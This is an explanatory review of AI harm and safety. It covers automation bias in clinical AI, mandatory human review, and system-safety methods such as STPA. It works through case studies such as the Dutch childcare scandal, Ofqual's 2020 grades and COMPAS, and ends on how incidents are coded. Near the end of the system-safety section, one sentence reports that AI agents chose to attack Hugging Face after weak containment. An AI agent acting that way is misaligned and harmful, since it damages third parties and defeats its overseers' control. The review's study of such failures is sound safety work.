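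Across all medical tasks, 76 of 87 comparisons reported positive results for clinicians working with AI. This is encouraging, but an average can hide automation bias, which causes harm when the AI is wrong. If clinicians read 1,000 scans and the AI is right about 900 of them, that harm occurs among the other 100.

| | Scans | Clinicians right without AI | Clinicians right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
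| AI is right | 900 | 720 | 855 |
| AI is wrong | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 895 |

A trial would report that AI raised clinicians' accuracy from 80 to 89.5 per cent. But the clinicians would be right only half as often as before on the scans that the AI gets wrong, and slightly less accurate overall than the AI alone. Strong and colleagues cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies which found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that combining their strengths seldom brings the full benefit.

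To measure automation bias, researchers have to show clinicians some wrong recommendations and count how many they reject. Asking people how much they trust the software is easier but less informative. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, 41 relied mainly on self-reports.

The review found 53 studies of software that explained its results or showed how uncertain they were. Of these, 38 reported that explanations such as heat maps of suspected lesions, similar past cases or confidence scores made results easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate. But 22 found that some explanations increased mental effort or made people rely on the software too much, so at least seven studies reported both benefits and drawbacks. A heat map shows a radiologist where to check, but it can also make a wrong finding look well supported.

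The order in which the reviewer and the software assess a case may matter too. In one study of bleeding inside the skull, AI worked best as a second reader alongside radiologists. A radiologist who records her own opinion first can't anchor on the software's, although this saves less time than showing her the software's opinion first.

Many of the studies took place in controlled settings, and only four of the 26 on treatment decisions measured effectiveness by patient outcomes. Reviewers at work may well do worse than volunteers in an experiment, because the volunteers usually have enough time and nobody disciplines them for disagreeing.

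### Whether to require human review

Regulators increasingly expect human review. Strong and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can monitor them and intervene. In the fraud example, even poor reviewers spare 1,485 innocent people, and good ones spare 3,960. A reviewer can also ask a claimant about facts that aren't in any database. Hoffmann recommends complaint procedures with human review partly because only people with enough money can go to court.

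Critics object that mandatory review shifts blame without reducing error. An organisation chooses the software and sets the caseload, then holds the employee who signs the decision responsible for its mistakes. Strong and colleagues describe hospital coding specialists who treat AI output as a rough draft, correct it, and take full responsibility for the result. This arrangement is reasonable if they have the time and training, but much less so for a caseworker with 17 minutes per file.

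A rule that only requires a human to make the decision is also easy to satisfy. UnitedHealth may defeat the contract claims by showing that physicians made every coverage decision, even if many of the denials were medically wrong.

Managers who count on reviewers may also accept worse software. If the fraud screen passes 90 per cent of honest claims instead of 95, it flags 9,900 honest people. Reviewers who clear 80 per cent of them leave 1,980 wrongly accused, twice as many as with the original screen. A screen that passes 99 per cent of honest claims would wrongly accuse 990 people without any reviewers, the same number as the original screen with reviewers who clear 80 per cent, although it would probably miss more fraud.

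The critics are right about rules that only require a human reviewer to be present. Their argument is much weaker against a rule that makes an organisation test its reviewers with known errors, publish how many they catch, and stop acting on the software's results if they catch too few.

Some agencies should not use the software. The Petrie-Flom Center's *The Use of AI by Government Healthcare Agencies* criticises American federal impact assessments for assuming that an agency will deploy AI, and proposes that agencies first ask whether they should use it for a given decision. An office should ask this if its reviewers clear only 30 per cent of the honest people the software flags and it can't afford better reviewers. Turning off the software would spare 3,465 innocent people and let 900 fraudulent claims through.

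## Accidents produced by organisations and rules

A benefits office with accurate software and careful reviewers can still ruin a family through deadlines, penalties or laws that neither the software nor the reviewers set. *System safety*, Leveson's branch of engineering, counts these rules as parts of the system too. Its central claim is that safety depends on how the parts interact, so testing each part separately cannot establish it.

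Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, describes a spacecraft whose computer disabled a thruster while the craft was still in the air. The software worked as designed, but its data wrongly indicated that the craft had landed. The same kind of accident can happen with office records. Suppose an appeals officer cancels a claimant's debt and correctly records this in the appeals file. A collection program correctly deducts every debt in its own file, but nobody has arranged for one file to update the other, so the claimant keeps repaying the cancelled debt.

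### Perrow, Vaughan and Leveson

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some accidents are *normal*, because in a complex system parts that work properly can combine in ways no designer foresaw. He doubted that extra safeguards would always help, since each one adds complexity. Kroll and colleagues mention a more recent case that illustrates his worry, in which a badly formatted update to a popular security program stopped a large fraction of the world's computers and disrupted transport and financial markets.

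Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and in 1996 described the *normalisation of deviance*. An organisation tolerates a fault because it has done no visible harm so far, and eventually stops regarding it as a fault. A benefits office would be doing this if one in ten of its debt letters was wrong, few people complained, and managers came to treat that error rate as normal.

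In Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which dates from the early 2000s, an accident is a failure of control. A *controller*, which may be a person, a program or an institution, takes *control actions* that affect a process and receives *feedback* about the results. It chooses its actions using a *process model*, which is its information about the current state of the process and may be wrong or out of date. Controllers form a hierarchy. For example, Parliament constrains an agency, which constrains its caseworkers. An accident can start at any level.

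According to Kroll and colleagues, Leveson responds to Perrow that more control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. Removing the hazard is better still, because it reduces both risk and complexity. For example, an office that always checks a claim before stopping a payment doesn't need an emergency procedure for restoring it.

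### Hazard analysis of a fraud screen

Leveson and Thomas built a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on this model. The benefits office could have followed STPA's four steps before it let the software stop payment on every flagged claim and gave staff six weeks to check each one.

The analyst first names the losses that the people affected refuse to accept. Here, a household might lose its home, or the treasury might pay people who are not entitled to the money. She then names the hazards that lead to these losses. The office may withhold money it owes (H1) or pay money it does not owe (H2). She negates each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "the office must not withhold money it owes". *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) points out that this step does not ensure that an analyst thinks of every loss, but it makes omissions visible so that others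 can challenge them.

In the second step, she draws the control structure. Engineers use a diagram with control actions pointing down and feedback pointing up, but a table holds the same information.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | The agency | Laws and budgets | Annual reports |
| Managers | Caseworkers and software | Procedures, targets, score threshold | Money recovered, complaints |
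| Software | Payments | Stopping a payment | Wage and claim records |
| Caseworkers | Payments | Restoring a payment, demanding money back | Claimants' documents |
| Appeals body | The agency's decisions | Rulings | Claimants' appeals |

The last column shows a weakness. Managers get regular figures on the money they recover but hear about an eviction only if somebody complains.

A controller's place in the structure may also depend on the organisation's rules. Rismani and colleagues give the example of a medical alert, which is advice as long as doctors may ignore it. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the software in effect controls the doctors.

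The third step is to identify when each control action would be unsafe. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four possibilities: a controller doesn't take an action that safety requires, takes an unsafe one, acts too early or too late, or stops too soon or continues too long. A complete entry names the controller, the action, which possibility applies, the circumstances and the hazard. An example is "the software stops a payment when an employer has reported wages in the wrong month, leading to H1".

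The fourth step is to work out how each unsafe action could come about, and to write a requirement that would prevent it.

| Kind | Unsafe control action | How it could happen | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | A caseworker does not restore payment to a claimant who has proved her income | Her payslips wait in a scanning office | Documents on stopped claims reach the caseworker within a day |
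| Unsafe when taken | The software stops payment on a correct claim | An employer reported wages in the wrong month | The software may request a check but not stop a payment |
| Wrong time | The office announces a stop after the claimant's rent is due | The letter program runs once a month | Notice arrives at least two weeks before any stop |
| Wrong duration | The collection program keeps deducting a cancelled debt | The appeals and debt files are separate | An appeal ruling ends the deductions automatically |

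A more accurate model would make some of these situations rarer, but three of the four causes lie in the office's own procedures, and testing the model on old claims would not reveal any of those three.

### Dobbe's seven lessons

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies seven lessons from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* to AI.

| Leveson's lesson, in brief | Dobbe's advice for AI |
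|---|---|
| Reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Look for hazards in the whole system |
| A chain of events can't adequately describe an accident | Ask which constraints were missing, and who should have enforced them |
| Probability may not be the best way to understand risk | Write down what the controller must know and be able to do |
| Operators' errors come from their surroundings | Keep designers', operators' and affected people's understanding of the system aligned |
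| Reliable software is not necessarily safe | Work out what the software must not do, including where it depends on suppliers |
| Systems drift towards higher risk | Use audits, investigations and incident reports to notice the drift |
| Blame is the enemy of safety | Make it safe for staff to report problems |

For the third lesson, Dobbe lists four conditions for adequate control. A controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. These conditions are also a good checklist for human review. The officials who heard appeals against Idaho's care budgets did not meet the second condition, because they had no power to change a budget.

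On the fourth lesson, Dobbe repeats three of Leveson's principles for helping operators. Operators should have more than one way to keep the system safe, be able to act in small steps, and see their reversible errors before the damage becomes unacceptable. A benefits office could apply the second principle by first reducing a doubtful payment by a tenth instead of stopping it.

The fifth lesson rests on Leveson's claim that nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. Robodebt fits this claim because its programmers correctly implemented a bad instruction, but Arkansas's error over cerebral palsy and the swapped formulas in Dutch probation do not.

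The seventh lesson also needs limits. A caseworker who fears punishment will hide an honest mistake, so nobody can learn from it. But the Robodebt officials who left a legal warning out of a cabinet proposal had not made an honest mistake, and an inquiry that refused to blame anyone would have excused them. Dobbe acknowledges the need for accountability and recommends a *just culture*, in which staff know in advance how their organisation will judge risky acts, who will take part in the judgement, and how to appeal.

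### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. Dobbe reports that it wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many ran up large debts and lost their homes or cars, and he links the affair to divorces and suicides. He writes that AI systems clearly played a central part. They did play a part, but that does not explain why the debts were so large.

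The tax authority's risk model scored benefit applications, and staff examined those with high scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority had unlawfully used applicants' nationality as an indicator in the model. Dobbe discusses this model together with SyRI, a separate government system that combined records from several agencies to find possible fraud. A court in The Hague ruled in 2020 that the law behind SyRI violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The benefits model helped determine which families came under suspicion and made foreigners more likely to be among them, but it did not determine how much they had to repay.

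That depended on the *recovery rule*, which was all or nothing. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves, and those who could not prove that they had paid their full share could lose the whole year's allowance. Suppose childcare costs €14,000, the allowance covers €12,000, and a mother has receipts for only €1,800 of her €2,000 share. She can account for €13,800 of the cost, so a proportionate rule would reduce her allowance to

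12,000 × 13,800 ÷ 14,000 ≈ €11,829

and she would repay €171. Under the all-or-nothing rule she owes €12,000, about 70 times as much. A perfectly accurate model, which selected only parents with real gaps in their paperwork, would still have led to ruinous demands.

The tax authority made this worse by treating gaps in paperwork as signs of fraud. It decided that many parents had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, which excluded them from the usual repayment plans.

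The courts should have corrected the error, but for years the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted that the law required full repayment. It abandoned this interpretation only in October 2019. In Leveson's terms, appeals were the feedback that should have revealed the hazard. Each lost appeal instead reinforced the tax authority's interpretation.

Parliament had passed the law without a general hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rule when it produced an absurd result. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the treatment of these parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It held the tax authority, ministers, the courts and parliament responsible. The government resigned in January 2021, after promising at least €30,000 to each wronged parent.

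The recovery rule seems to have had more effect on the size of the harm, and the model on who was harmed. If the model had been fair but the rule unchanged, the state would have ruined a different group of families. A proportionate rule would not have stopped the same model from discriminating, but most of the debts would have been small.

Dobbe reaches a compatible conclusion using his four conditions. The system used illegitimate inputs, lacked safeguards, and did not account for what a false accusation would do to a family's finances and health. He argues that designers who had considered those effects could have ruled out unjustified accusations and provided a proper way to contest them. He is probably right about the accusations, but designers at a tax office can't change a statute, so someone with more authority would have had to act on their analysis.

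### Six organisational errors

Kroll and colleagues, in their July 2026 paper, draw six recurring errors from past disasters and look for them in AI development.

| Error | Past example | Possible form in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | The Therac-25 radiation machine, whose operators and regulators discounted early incidents | Developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Bad incentives | Boeing's 737 MAX | Managers reward releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
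| Permanent rush | The submarine USS *Scorpion*, lost after the US Navy cut back its overhaul | Companies release test versions that others come to depend on |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Companies sideline research on harms |
| Assuming that safe components make a safe system | Chernobyl | Developers rely on filters and guard models |
| Kicking the can | The crash of Air France flight 447 | Providers make the human reviewer answerable for errors |

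The bank is a good example of an organisation hiding bad news. Its risk department found in a stress test that rising interest rates would endanger its bonds, and responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and a run by its depositors led to its collapse.

*Kicking the can* means passing responsibility down to whoever operates the system. Kroll and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. A nurse may become one if a chatbot recommends a dangerous drug and her hospital expected her to catch the error.

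These categories are more useful for investigating accidents than for sorting them. Kroll and colleagues place Chernobyl under three of the six, and the Dutch scandal would also fit several. Their examples all come from known disasters, so they can't show how much each error raises the risk.

They recommend appointing critics to question safety claims, but note that experiments with an official devil's advocate have found limited effects when colleagues regard the dissent as a formality. A critic needs independence, information and some power over the decision. They also warn that documentation can be useful but can become an empty ritual.

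Kroll and colleagues see a partial model in how large internet companies keep their services running. Managers agree beforehand on an *error budget*, the amount of failure they will tolerate, and expect to delay new features once a service has used it up. A benefits office could similarly promise to suspend its software if more than 2 per cent of the stopped payments in a weekly sample were stopped wrongly. The number matters less than agreeing on it before there is pressure to continue. However, an error budget accepts some failures, and Kroll and colleagues distinguish this from safety engineering, which aims to avoid the defined losses altogether.

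### Trials on machine-learning systems

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applies STPA to software that generates images from text. It compares STPA with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method that examines a system part by part. An FMEA analyst scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to decide which failures to address first.

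Each method produced 22 entries for the preparation of training data. Both revealed that a filter meant to remove other languages might also delete new English words, including words that particular social groups use, so the software could work poorly for artists from those groups. STPA also revealed problems between teams. For example, the ethics staff might give the product team their filtering requirements too late to use.

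Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours, not counting the interviews and workshops that supplied the information. The researchers did the analyses themselves, and none had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They called the results illustrative and incomplete. Nobody knew how many faults there were to find, so the equal counts can't show which method is better.

In 2024, Rismani and colleagues studied three kinds of system: a statistical model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a learning program that adjusts insulin doses, and software that generates images. They found that the four steps worked for all three but needed changes. Analysts had to consider losses such as privacy and creativity, and scenarios in which retraining or a new use changes what a system does after its safeguards are in place. In the sepsis case, a doctor who misreads an acceptably accurate alert, or trusts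 it too much, may still make a wrong diagnosis. An audit of the model alone could miss this hazard.

In this study too, the lead author did the analysis, then checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. This is reasonable evidence that STPA can be applied to such systems. Neither study measured whether teams that used STPA had fewer accidents than teams that did not.

Developers may also be reluctant to use STPA. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) reports interviews with 30 people who worked on the ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. They liked its structure, but one product manager said such methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Others doubted that control and feedback could represent social relationships, or did not know where to draw the boundary around a model with no fixed use. These were first impressions after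 an introduction of about five minutes. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) also describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts.

### Does it explain too much?

Critics can object that this view fits any disaster, because an investigator who already knows the outcome will always find a missing or inadequate control. If an office had no rule against stopping correct payments, the investigator can say that a control was missing, and if it had such a rule, that the control was inadequate.

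This criticism is fair for many accident reports, but STPA is done before an accident, so later events can show that its results were wrong. An office can date its list of unsafe actions and later count how many of its incidents were on it. If 30 out of 40 were, the analysis missed a quarter. A very long list would include most incidents without being much use, so the office should also compare its list with one from a method that takes less work.

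In one comparison of three methods, STPA identified the most risks, but its reliability and validity were weak to moderate. *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* argues more broadly that the field's methods lack evidence of reliability and validity, and that few can predict behaviour.

Rismani and colleagues accept that the analyst's values and assumptions affect the result, and suggest comparing lists from several analysts. The overlap between lists also gives a rough estimate of what everyone missed. Suppose one analyst finds 20 unsafe actions, another finds 24, and 16 are on both lists. The second analyst found 80 per cent of the first one's items. If they worked independently, her 24 items are about 80 per cent of the total, which is therefore about 30. Together they have listed 28, so about two are missing. Real analysts tend to notice the same obvious problems,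 so the number missed is probably higher.

STPA also does not estimate how likely each scenario is. Leveson thinks such probabilities are unknowable for complex systems, and an invented number can give false confidence. But an office with 22 unsafe actions and money to prevent five has to choose which five. FMEA's scores are crude, but they make the choice explicit.

The remaining objection is that attention to organisations takes effort away from improving models. In the benefits office, the model wrongly flags 350 claims a month, and each flag stops payment for six weeks. Each month's errors therefore leave households without money they are owed for a combined 2,100 weeks.

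| Change | Household-weeks without money, per month of flagged claims |
|---|---|
| None | 2,100 |
| Halve the model's false positives | 1,050 |
| Check every flagged claim within a week | 350 |
| Check before stopping payment | 0, if the checks are right |

In this office, changing the procedure helps more than a much better model would. But when a program overlooks a tumour on a scan, a better complaints procedure will not lead anyone to find it in time. Kroll and colleagues agree that reliable components are necessary, but argue that they are not sufficient.

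System safety accounts are less convincing when they reject questions about risk "from AI" itself as a distraction from present harms. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, their containment was inadequate, and system safety explains that failure well. But the agents also chose to attack, and preventing that choice requires work on the models.

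## Sorting a reported incident into a category

A safety engineer inside an organisation can interview its staff and draw its control structure, but people who maintain incident databases usually have only a few news articles about each event. A *coder*, meaning anyone who assigns the labels, has to use these articles to decide what went wrong.

### From news story to record

The coder first checks whether the system's behaviour contributed to the harm. CSET's coding rules, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, let the coder answer "maybe" if the link is unclear. Headlines are a poor guide to the cause. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites a headline blaming an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, which the broadcaster's own investigation blamed on human error. The researchers also had language models compare each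 of their records with a primary source, and as a result corrected 76 records and found two that the source contradicted.

Next, the coder decides where the incident begins and ends. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) treats one harmful event, or one continuous episode, as one incident. Later investigations, lawsuits, fines and recalls belong to the same incident. Under this rule, all of Robodebt is one incident, and so is a single wrongly stopped payment.

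Raw counts of reported incidents are hard to interpret because one entry can cover many cases of harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, which covered two cases. The 12 entries they found for 2025 covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases, because a few summarised the experience of many users.

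Several articles may also describe the same event. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, grouped 264,776 news reports by computer. At first they merged reports in chains, so that if A matched B and B matched C, all three became one incident. This produced a single "incident" with more than 260,000 reports. They then required every report in a group to match every other, which split some incidents, and 351 known incidents in a test came out as 476. *Whose Risks Count?* deliberately errs towards splitting too, on the grounds that a duplicate left by a missed merge is better than an incident lost to a wrong one. That is sensible for a library of cases, but anyone counting incidents has to allow for the duplicates.

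The coder then records cause, timing, intent and harm in separate fields, because none of them can be inferred from the others. An incident can have several causes, and the record should list them all. For example, the cuts to care hours in Arkansas resulted from two software faults and the state's own choice of how many hours to allot.

Finally, the coder records which facts are unknown, because an empty field may mean either that a harm did not occur or that no journalist asked about it.

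### What the four schemes sort by

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) introduced CSET's AI Harm Framework, which sorts incidents by harm. An event qualifies only if an AI system's behaviour is directly linked to harm that someone or something suffers or might suffer. CSET divides harm into *tangible* harm, which people can observe and verify, and *intangible* harm, which they cannot observe directly or which has no physical or material effect. CSET's *Understanding AI Harms* also separates a harm *event*, which has happened, from a harm *issue*, which might happen. CSET applied its scheme to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, and then stopped. The six mechanisms that Hoffmann later derived from this work add the causes that the original framework lacks.

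The AI Risk Repository, which researchers at MIT maintain, has two taxonomies. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, built them from 1,612 risks in 65 earlier classifications. The *causal taxonomy* has three fields:

- *Entity*: whether a human or an AI system made the decision or took the action that causes the risk.
- *Intent*: whether the outcome was expected or unexpected in pursuing a goal.
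- *Timing*: whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

Each field also has the value "other", for cases that are ambiguous or that the source leaves open. The *domain taxonomy* sorts risks by subject into seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues made both taxonomies for risks that people had written about, most of which were hypothetical. They coded intent as "other" for 31 per cent of these risks. Newspaper articles are rarely more explicit than research papers, so people sorting reported incidents will probably need "other" often too.

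AIAAIC, whose public spreadsheet Raji and colleagues used, has a harm taxonomy written for the general public. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) divides harm into nine types and 69 specific harms, such as loss of benefits or loss of livelihood. Coders can choose as many as apply, and they mark each one as *actual* if public sources explicitly report it or *potential* if the sources suggest it is reasonably likely. The taxonomy covers ordinary algorithms and automation as well as AI, but it does not classify causes.

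The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) scheme does include causes. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* that its developers built it from the AI Incident Database, and that it records the system's purpose, its technologies and the technical fault that caused the incident. Of the four schemes, it is the closest to an engineer's view and the hardest to apply from press reports alone.

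### England's exam grades in 2020

The British government cancelled the summer 2020 exams because of COVID-19. Many pupils in England needed A-level grades to enter university, so Ofqual, the exam regulator, had to produce grades without exams. For each subject, it asked schools for the grade each pupil would probably have got and a ranking of the pupils.

Ofqual's formula started with the grades that the school's pupils had received in the subject in recent years. It adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors, then assigned the resulting grades in order of rank. Suppose a school's last 60 chemistry pupils earned 3 As, 12 Bs, 30 Cs and 15 lower grades, and this year's class of 20 has a similar record. The class gets one A, four Bs, ten Cs and five lower grades. The pupil ranked second gets a B, however good her work was, and nobody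 can get the top grade of A*.

Such statistics mean little for very small classes, so Ofqual used the teachers' grades for those classes instead. Teachers' grades were higher than the formula's, and private schools had more small classes, so this exception favoured private-school pupils.

Ofqual published the A-level results on 13 August. Nearly 40 per cent of the grades were lower than the teachers had proposed, and some pupils lost their university places. After four days of protest the government gave pupils their teachers' grades, unless the formula had given them a higher one.

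Here is how a coder might reasonably classify the case.

| Scheme | Likely verdict |
|---|---|
| CSET | Outside the scheme if the formula is not AI; otherwise a harm event, and tangible for a pupil who lost a place |
| MIT, causal | Human or AI; intent disputed; after deployment |
| MIT, domain | Lack of capability or robustness; perhaps unfair discrimination |
| AIAAIC | Lost opportunity and anxiety; perhaps discrimination |
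| GMF | Goal: awarding grades. Method: a statistical formula. Failure: a target that did not fit individual pupils |
| 2016 list | Negative side effect |

A coder with a strict definition of AI would leave the Ofqual case out of CSET's scheme because Ofqual's formula was a fixed statistical procedure. AIAAIC's scheme plainly includes the case.

The entity field is hard to fill in because people chose the formula and a computer applied it. "Human" seems the better answer, since the computer only followed the formula. But by that reasoning, every incident involving a fixed rule would be classified as "human", and the field would only record what kind of software was involved.

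Intent is even harder to classify. Nobody at Ofqual wanted to give a good pupil a bad grade, but when Ofqual tested its method on the 2019 results, many pupils got a different grade from the one they had earned. Read literally, the MIT definition makes the resulting harm intentional, because some wrong grades were an expected result of pursuing a goal. Hoffmann treats doubtful cases as unintentional, and would presumably do so here. Her rule seems better for this case, because the MIT wording would make errors intentional if the designer had measured the error rate, but unintentional if the designer had never tested the system.

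The timing field and the 2016 list also classify the incident differently. Pupils suffered the harm after deployment, but the problem began when Ofqual chose its target. The 2016 test is whether the system would still have done harm if it had learned perfectly from unlimited data. It would have, if the target was to keep each school's grades in line with its past results. With more data, the system would have reproduced those results more exactly, and the harm to an outstanding pupil at a weak school would still have been a side effect.

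One could also describe the target as the grade that each pupil would have earned in the exam. A school's history cannot show that, so the case would then be one of Raji and colleagues' impossible tasks. Both descriptions are reasonable. Ofqual had to balance fairness to each pupil against stable national results, and the label depends on which of the two the coder considers the real objective. Such disagreements usually come from missing facts, but this one does not, because Ofqual published its method in detail.

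### COMPAS and unequal error rates

COMPAS is a commercial score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of several thousand people in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the following two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not arrested again, but rated higher risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
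| Arrested again, but rated lower risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Rated higher risk, and arrested again | 63% | 59% |

The first two rows are percentages calculated separately for people who were arrested again and people who were not. ProPublica concluded from them that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which sold the score, pointed to the last row, a percentage of the people rated higher risk. That rating meant roughly the same chance of another arrest for Black and white defendants.

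Both were right about the numbers, and an imperfect score generally can't satisfy both. Suppose 50 people in one group of 100 will be arrested again, and 20 in another group of 100. In each group, a score flags 60 per cent of the people who will be arrested again, and 60 per cent of the people it flags are arrested again.

| | Arrested again | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Share of the others flagged |
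|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group with 50 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 of 50, or 40% |
| Group with 20 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 8 of 80, or 10% |

The score is equally reliable for both groups, but among people who will not be arrested again, those in the first group are four times as likely to be flagged. This gap follows from the groups' different arrest rates, so it alone doesn't show that anything in the software is broken.

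A coder who records only malfunctions might therefore leave COMPAS out. Hoffmann's "AI failure" covers biased results, so it includes COMPAS if one accepts ProPublica's measure of bias. The MIT subdomain "unequal performance across groups" also depends on which measure one accepts. It seems best to record discrimination as the harm and mark the cause as disputed. There may also be a real fault, because arrest is a proxy for crime. If the police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, the score has learned from bad labels, as the benefits office's model did. ProPublica's table cannot show whether this happened, because it relies on the same arrests.

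### How often coders agree

If two coders disagree on most incidents, any count based on their labels is unreliable. Suppose they sort 100 incidents into accidents and other events. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of incidents they label the same way, but some of those matches will be due to chance.

| | Second coder: accident | Second coder: other |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: accident | 60 | 10 |
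| First coder: other | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80. But each of them calls 70 per cent of the incidents accidents, and two people who did that at random would agree on

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent

*Cohen's kappa* removes the luck. With Pₒ for the observed agreement and Pₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The coders agreed on 80 per cent of the incidents, which is about half of the possible improvement on chance, or a kappa of about 0.5. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Researchers conventionally call 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect, though these limits have no mathematical basis. Raw agreement is least informative where one label dominates. If each coder had called 90 per cent of the incidents accidents, the same 80 per cent agreement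 would have given a kappa of −0.11.

Published figures cover quite different tasks. Zhang and colleagues had experts apply labels based on the MIT taxonomies and the risk levels in European law. Mengesha and colleagues had people and a language model decide whether incidents matched two narrowly worded questions. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) identifies the work tasks involved in each incident, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) looks for users who relied too much on a system. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) has six classes of failure. Engineers sorted AI service breakdowns into four root causes in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025).

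| Study | Incidents compared | Kappa, person and person | Kappa, model and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2,285 | 0.74 | |
| Mengesha and colleagues, two questions | | 0.56 and 0.68 | 0.69 and 0.81 |
| *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* | 100 | 0.89 | 0.76, then 0.97 |
| *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* | 100 | | 0.53 |
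| *Evaluation Blindness* | 20 | 1.00 | |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | 31 | 0.89 | |

The figure of 0.74 is the most relevant to the MIT scheme and comes from by far the largest sample. But it is probably too high, because a language model had filled in the labels before the two experts saw them. If both experts keep the model's label in half the incidents and agree on 60 per cent of the rest, they will agree on 80 per cent overall.

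In *Evaluation Blindness*, two coders agreed on the class of all 20 incidents, but the sample is too small to rule out disagreement on 14 per cent of all cases. One of the coders had invented the classes, and they considered some of the cases ambiguous. For example, a chatbot that made up legal citations fit one class by its mechanism and another by its legal consequences, and both coders happened to classify it by consequence. A written rule for such cases would be safer than relying on two people to make the same choice again.

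The engineers' 0.89 is more encouraging. They chose from a small number of causes, used a rulebook they had revised after a trial, and had technical knowledge of the services, which a coder working from newspapers lacks.

To refine AIAAIC's taxonomy, Abercrombie and colleagues had volunteers make more than 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents, in nine rounds between February and April 2024. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can handle more than two coders, and rewrote the definitions that the volunteers interpreted differently. They had not yet tried the taxonomy on anyone outside their own group. CSET used a more traditional method, in which two people coded each incident independently before a peer review, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3*.

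### Language models as coders

Volunteers cannot read several hundred thousand reports, so researchers increasingly use language models to classify them. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes a tool that has classified the whole AI Incident Database. It first summarises an incident and assigns MIT categories. In a separate step, it rates the severity of ten kinds of harm using only the extracted facts, because commentary in news reports had distorted its ratings. Spot checks suggested that its severity ratings differed from a person's by one or two points for about 20 per cent of incidents. Mylius advises readers to treat the trends as illustrative. MIT, whose *AI Incident Tracker* grew out of this work, now claims that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other.

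Mengesha and colleagues' model agreed with people more often than the people agreed with each other. *Unmitigated?* (2026) found the same pattern when a model looked for mentions of AI risk in company documents. This can happen when the model is more accurate than the people. If two people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, they will agree on 68 per cent of cases. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time will agree with either of them on 77 per cent. But a model can also agree with people because both relied on the same misleading article, and Mengesha and colleagues call their comparison only a sanity check.

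Some of the high agreement figures for models come from testing them on cases already used to improve their instructions. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, the researchers compared the model's answers with their own on 100 incidents, improved its instructions and then tested it on the same 100. Kappa rose from 0.76 to 0.97. Testing on new incidents would have shown how much of that gain was real. The overreliance study describes a sample in which the model had labelled half of the incidents as overreliance, but its table gives the model's rate in that sample as 37 per cent, so either the description or the table must be wrong.

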